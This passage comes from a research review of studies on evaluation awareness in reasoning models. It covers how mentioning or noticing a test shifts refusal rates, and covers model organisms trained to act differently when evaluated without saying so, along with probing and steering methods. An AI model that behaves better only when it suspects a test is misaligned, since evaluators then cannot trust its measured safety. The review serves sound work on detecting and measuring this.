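Suppression inside the network can also hide an effect, so a researcher who sees only the model's answers can greatly underestimate how much an injection changed. Lederman and Mahowald decoded the middle layers in runs where the model denied an injection. They found that "yes" was far more probable relative to "no" than in runs without an injection, and that the difference disappeared only in the last layers. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection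 rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

Researchers can test these possibilities by grading the first sentence after steering starts separately from the finished answer, and by measuring whether the change in activations shrinks from layer to layer. If the model is counteracting the steering, disabling the components that seem responsible should strengthen the effect. Researchers must also search over enough layers and strengths, since the function vectors that Da Silva and colleagues tested worked much more often after such a search. If the effect stays weak in the first sentence, across layers and at every strength that leaves the text coherent, irrelevance is the more likely explanation.

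## One question, several tools: does noticing a test change behaviour?

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use. Reasoning models sometimes write that the user may be testing them, which researchers call *verbalized evaluation awareness*. According to OpenAI, awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Researchers measuring the effect disagree about its size and sometimes about its direction. Between them, they have inserted sentences, removed sentences, compared unaltered runs and steered activations. Their disagreement is also evidence of how much an answer can depend on the tool.

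### Eight models and three comparisons

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found very small effects. They tested eight open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B, on four benchmarks of 500 items each. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, scenarios in which misaligned conduct would be useful to the model, moral dilemmas and political statements. The researchers compared answers with and without a mention of testing in three ways:

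- *Insertion*: They took reasoning that did not mention a test, inserted a sentence that did, and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a reflective sentence about something else at the same place.
- *Removal*: They cut the reasoning just before it first mentioned a test and resampled, up to 20 times, until the model finished without a mention. As a control, they resampled from just after the mention.
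- *Natural comparison*: They ran each prompt ten times, separated the runs that mentioned a test from those that did not, and compared the most common answer in each group.

They measured the difference between two sets of answers with Cohen's ω. In its usual form, with pₐ and qₐ as the shares of answer a with and without the mention, it is

ω = √( Σ (pₐ − qₐ)² / qₐ )

If two answers are equally common without the mention, a shift of 3 percentage points gives an ω of 0.06. The table shows the largest effects after pooling all eight models.

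| Comparison | Largest effect |
|---|---|
| Insertion a third of the way through the reasoning | ω of 0.06 |
| Insertion at the very start | 11.3 points towards noncommittal political answers (ω of 0.27) |
| Removal | ω of 0.12 |
| Natural comparison | 3.7 points (ω of 0.31), mainly on harmful requests |

The effect in the natural comparison looks small in percentage points but not in ω, which gives more weight to changes in rare answers. If an answer's frequency rises from 1.5 to 5.2 per cent, ω is about 0.30. A shift of that size in how often a model gives a harmful answer could matter a great deal to a safety evaluator.

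Pooling also hides differences between models. On the political benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers while other models became noncommittal, so their shifts partly cancelled out. Most of the effect on harmful requests came from Qwen3-32B.

### A different result for Kimi K2.5

Aranguri and Bloom reached a different conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), a joint study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They tested Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a benchmark of requests that could threaten national security or public safety. According to Aranguri, sentences about testing cause the model to refuse more often.

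Their designs resembled those of Knecht and colleagues. They added a sentence about testing to reasoning that had none, and compared continuations from just before and just after a sentence the model had written itself. In the second comparison, the sentence accounted for the change in how often Kimi complied.

Knecht and colleagues tested Kimi too, and its answers to harmful requests hardly changed (ω below 0.08), so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. The choice of requests may explain it, because the models in the larger study seldom gave unsafe answers to begin with. If a model already refuses 97 per cent of requests, mentioning a test can raise that rate by at most 3 points. The harmful requests in FORTRESS are worded adversarially, which leaves more room for refusals to rise.

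Aranguri and Bloom also found that newer open-weight models mention testing more often. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes one model whose rate roughly doubled between two releases. The later release differed only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. If mentioning testing makes a model refuse more often, the later release could score as safer on a benchmark without being safer in use.

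### What each comparison can identify

Insertion measures the effect of adding a sentence to reasoning that the model wrote without it. As in the blackmail experiments, the model may ignore the sentence, or the sentence may be too generic to affect the decision. Knecht and colleagues used the same few sentences for all their benchmarks, so their insertions were generic. Their control accounts for the disturbance that any inserted sentence causes, but it can't recover an effect lost because the model ignored the sentence about testing. Prefill awareness could weaken the effect further.

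Knecht and colleagues propose that inserting the sentence at the start has a larger effect because models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. That would explain why inserting it a third of the way through had almost no effect on political answers (ω of 0.01). But a sentence at the start could also have more effect because no earlier reasoning counteracts it and it can influence every later step. Forcing answers with differently worded stubs just before the later insertion point would help separate these explanations.

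Removing the sentence is meant to show what the model would have done without it, but some models keep writing it again. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) tried Aranguri and Bloom's removal design on Qwen3-32B. They found that 66 per cent of the continuations from before the sentence made the same kind of remark about testing again. Of these, 53 per cent did so within one sentence and 78 per cent within four.

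This makes the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose mentioning the test raises refusals by 30 points, whether the mention comes early or late. If 66 per cent of the "without" group mention it anyway, the two groups will differ by only about 10 points.

Knecht and colleagues avoided that problem by resampling until no mention remained, but this introduces a selection effect. Most models needed several attempts, and many traces reached the limit of 20. As with counterfactual++ importance, the comparison loses the traces in which the idea was most resilient. The filter also depends on what the model writes after the cut. If a model tends to mention testing when it is about to refuse, discarding continuations that mention testing also discards refusals, even if the mentions have no effect on the answer.

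Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't is the natural approach and stays on-policy, but researchers don't choose which runs mention one. The two groups may therefore differ in other ways, most clearly when they contain different prompts. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that QwQ-32B carried out 16.4 per cent of tasks when its reasoning showed test awareness and 38.8 per cent when it did not. They think this is because the tasks in the unaware group were less harmful.

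Knecht and colleagues compared runs on the same prompt, which removes this confounder. Others can remain, since a run that dwells on the dangers of a request may be more likely both to mention a test and to refuse. Comparing only the most common answers can also hide an effect. If mentioning a test raised refusals from 60 to 90 per cent of runs, refusal would be the most common answer in both groups, and the comparison would show no change.

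### What the model takes the test to be about

A single "mentions a test" category can combine thoughts that lead to different answers. Zhuang and Aranguri distinguish remarks that the user is testing the model's capabilities, such as its ability to follow instructions, from remarks that the user is testing its safety, such as its willingness to refuse. They chose the 55 FORTRESS prompts that produced the most mentions of testing and ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each.

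| What the reasoning mentions | Runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of capabilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test, but not what it is for | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The model refused in about 62 per cent of the runs that mention a test, 27 points more than in the rest. This gap is much larger than the 3.7 points in the study of eight models, partly because Zhuang and Aranguri chose prompts that elicited such mentions and used the model that had shown the strongest effect on harmful requests. The figures also pool all the prompts, so some of the gap may reflect which requests lead the model to mention a test.

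To test for a causal effect, they took one run that did not mention testing for each of 52 prompts. In each run, they replaced a sentence of the reasoning with a short remark about testing and sampled 50 continuations. They compared 11 remarks with the neutral "The user is testing me." All six remarks about safety raised refusals, by 1.4 to 12.9 points, and four of the five about capabilities lowered them, by 2.3 to 10.0 points. (One passage in the paper describes these as changes in compliance, which reverses their direction, but the rest of the paper matches the result here.) Refusals differed by 21.9 points between the main pair of remarks, one about following complex instructions and the other about the ability to refuse.

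Inserted sentences can therefore change this model's decisions even though they are off-policy. A near-zero average could come from remarks that push the model in opposite directions, or from remarks too vague to push it either way. But the experiment compares one remark about testing with another, so it doesn't show how much the model refuses after such a remark compared with no remark.

The distinction also matters for steering. Zhuang and Aranguri added a published evaluation-awareness vector to Qwen3-32B's activations. Steering towards awareness raised the share of mentions that were only about capabilities from 28.9 to 57.0 per cent, and lowered the share that were only about safety from 43.9 to 19.4 per cent. An evaluator who counted mentions would see more awareness, but most of it would be the kind associated with compliance.

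### When the sentence goes and the behaviour stays

A model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them. To study this, researchers need a behaviour that reveals what the model has noticed. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues created one by further training a Nemotron model on documents stating that it writes Python type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in ordinary use. More type hints than usual then indicate that the model is acting as if it is being tested.

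A short study by UK AISI used a simpler version of this model. When told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, the model used type hints about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when told that it was in ordinary use. Nearly all the extra use came from runs in which the model mentioned the evaluation, which suggests that reading its reasoning would reveal that it was aware of being evaluated.

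Resampling gave a less reassuring result. The researcher took runs that mentioned the evaluation and resampled them, from the start or from the paragraph before the mention, until the mention was gone or 20 attempts had failed. The model still used type hints about half the time, compared with only 25 per cent when it had to answer without reasoning. The researcher suggests that the remaining reasoning can pass on the evaluation's influence without mentioning it, for example by emphasising professional coding standards.

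The published estimates suggest the same thing about the ordinary runs. In about 60 of every 100 runs, the model mentioned the evaluation and used type hints, and in about 10 it used them without mentioning the evaluation. At most about 40 runs had no mention, so the model used type hints in at least a quarter of those, twice the rate in ordinary use. Dividing the 10 by all 100 runs instead gives 10%, which is close to the rate in ordinary use and hides the effect.

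Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), used similar models and resampled the reasoning until they detected no mentions of being tested. The effect that remained varied widely between models. Type hints were still 7.0 percentage points more common for evaluation prompts than for matched prompts about ordinary use in the Nemotron model, and 65.3 points more common in a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

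These experiments show that a model can act on an evaluation without mentioning it. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens elsewhere, because the training documents directly linked evaluation to a simple habit. In the UK AISI study, the evaluation was also mentioned explicitly in the prompts, and small changes to their wording greatly weakened the effect.

Models without such training show signs of the same separation. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a system prompt warning of an imminent review by safety researchers made Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests and Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. Changing the prompt keeps all the reasoning on-policy, but it may do more than reveal a test. Claude could have taken the presence of safety researchers as a sign that the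 requests were legitimate.

A fall in the number of mentions is therefore hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's tests of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of evaluations, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. The rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. The newer model may have noticed more evaluations during the interactions but mentioned fewer, or it may have recognised them only when asked.

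### Looking for unstated awareness in the activations

Probes could settle such cases if they detected what the model had noticed. Montoya and colleagues trained probes on non-coding prompts and applied them to the resampled coding answers. The probes distinguished evaluation prompts from others with an AUROC of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. The activations therefore still contained information about the prompt, but by Harding's standard this doesn't show that the model used that information to choose type hints.

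Donnelly and colleagues set a harder task. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using ten probes and two other kinds of interpretability method built on the original model, but none did so reliably.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A probe can distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, on average, without detecting whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. The symbol is also an imperfect label for safety research, because it mostly marks exam-like questions unless the prompt announces an evaluation. The model produced it on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, but on only 5.0 per cent of requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.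 Telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3 per cent.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared a probe's score for each prompt with how clearly the model's output mentioned an evaluation. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and mostly no better than for a random direction. Yet steering along the probe's direction made four of the models mention evaluations more. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, which left little variation to predict and makes the low correlation less informative.

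### Steering awareness up and down

Steering can affect a model's awareness of being tested even when the model never states it. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe on reasoning about evaluation, then adjusted 800 rows of each model's weights along the probe's direction. In QwQ-32B, the share of HarmBench runs that mentioned an evaluation fell from 22.9 per cent to 0 or rose to 54.7 per cent, depending on the direction of the change.

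The effect on behaviour varied with the task and the model. Steering towards test awareness made the models carry out harmful tasks more often when the details were obviously fictitious, such as a website address containing ".mock". With realistic details, steering towards awareness increased compliance in some models, but in Qwen3-32B steering away from it doubled the compliance rate. A model that suspects a test may refuse because it expects to be checked, or it may comply because it expects no real harm to result.

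The best-known steering result for a production model comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and is described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Anthropic's researchers picked internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content, and steered against them. For some of these features, the model mentioned evaluations much less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if part of its good conduct depended on suspecting a test.

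However, in a scenario with a manipulative email, suppressing a feature for suspicious content could make the model less cautious about the email as well as the evaluator. Random vectors control for general disturbance but not for this added effect. A later Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing one awareness vector moderately raised misaligned behaviour, while suppressing the other awareness vectors or random controls had much smaller effects. The result therefore depends on which vector researchers label "evaluation awareness".

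*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* gives a clearer example from Kimi K2.5. Of four steering strategies taken from Claude's system cards, only one worked on Kimi, and it changed both awareness and harmfulness. A new strategy raised or lowered awareness depending on its strength, but reduced harm at every strength. If harmfulness depended on awareness alone, raising and lowering awareness should not both have reduced harm.

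### Separating awareness from refusal

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to measure this overlap in QwQ-32B. They looked for neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed thousands of these neurons at their average activity in the sentences that didn't mention a test. Mentions of a test almost disappeared, and the model refused less often.

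Refusals also fell on questions where the model mentioned no test either with or without the intervention, so the missing sentences do not fully explain the fall. On these questions, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered refusals from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, while fixing as many random neurons lowered them only to 54.5 per cent.

To find out why, the researchers kept the part of each layer's output that pointed along a direction associated with refusal. If the intervention changes the output by Δ, and r is the refusal direction with length 1, they apply only

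Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · r) r

For example, if Δ is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the change becomes (0, 4). Mentions stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals came back. Feng and colleagues divided the total fall into three parts:

| Part of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Runs that would have mentioned a test | 4–10% |
| Other runs, from weaker unstated awareness or other internal changes | 39–47% |
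| Direct effect along the refusal direction | 48–57% |

If a tenth of runs mention a test and the intervention affects every run equally, those runs will account for only a tenth of the fall. So the small share from runs that mention a test doesn't mean the sentence is unimportant in those runs.

The effect along the refusal direction also has two possible explanations. Some of the chosen neurons may respond to dangerous requests in general, in which case their effect on refusal doesn't depend on noticing a test. But if a neuron becomes active because the model has noticed a test, and that activity then promotes refusal, the effect is one way that noticing changes behaviour. Comparing the neurons' activity on equally harmful requests that do and don't look like tests would help distinguish these explanations.

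On the AgentHarm benchmark, when Feng and colleagues fixed only 1,000 neurons, mentions of being tested fell sharply but refusals stayed near their usual level. Refusals fell more as they fixed more neurons, after mentions were already close to zero. An evaluator who steers until the model stops mentioning the test entirely may therefore be weakening refusal directly, and could mistake the result for the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

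### Sources of the disagreement

Some of the conflict comes from the methods, since results differed even when the model and questions stayed the same. On Qwen3-32B and FORTRESS, insertion produced clear differences, while removal gave no usable result because the model kept returning to the idea. In the study of eight models, the same kind of sentence had almost no effect on political answers when placed in the first third of the reasoning, but shifted them by 11.3 points when placed at the start.

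Some results differ even when the method stays the same. The notice about safety researchers moved Claude and Qwen in opposite directions, and resampling left gaps of 7.0 and 65.3 points in two models with similar training. The benchmark most likely explains the conflicting results for Kimi K2.5, though the inserted wording and the way answers were counted may have contributed.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from stating the claims imprecisely. Knecht and colleagues found that *writing* about a test usually has little effect on the answer. The type-hint experiments found that behaviour can depend on a test even when the model no longer writes about it. Both can be true of the same model. Deleting the sentence about the test does not necessarily change what the model noticed. Steering can, but evidence from Kimi and QwQ suggests that it often also changes refusal or harmfulness directly.

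Running all the comparisons on one model would show how much of the remaining disagreement is real. Kimi K2.5 would be a natural choice, using both FORTRESS and the easier safety benchmark. Researchers could use the same remarks about testing throughout, count refusals in every run instead of taking the most common answer, and report how many traces they dropped. They could also rewrite each request so that it looks less like a test but asks for the same thing. If refusals fell when the requests were rewritten but not when the remark about testing was removed, the likely cause would be awareness of the test that the model didn't state, as long as the rewritten requests seemed equally harmful.
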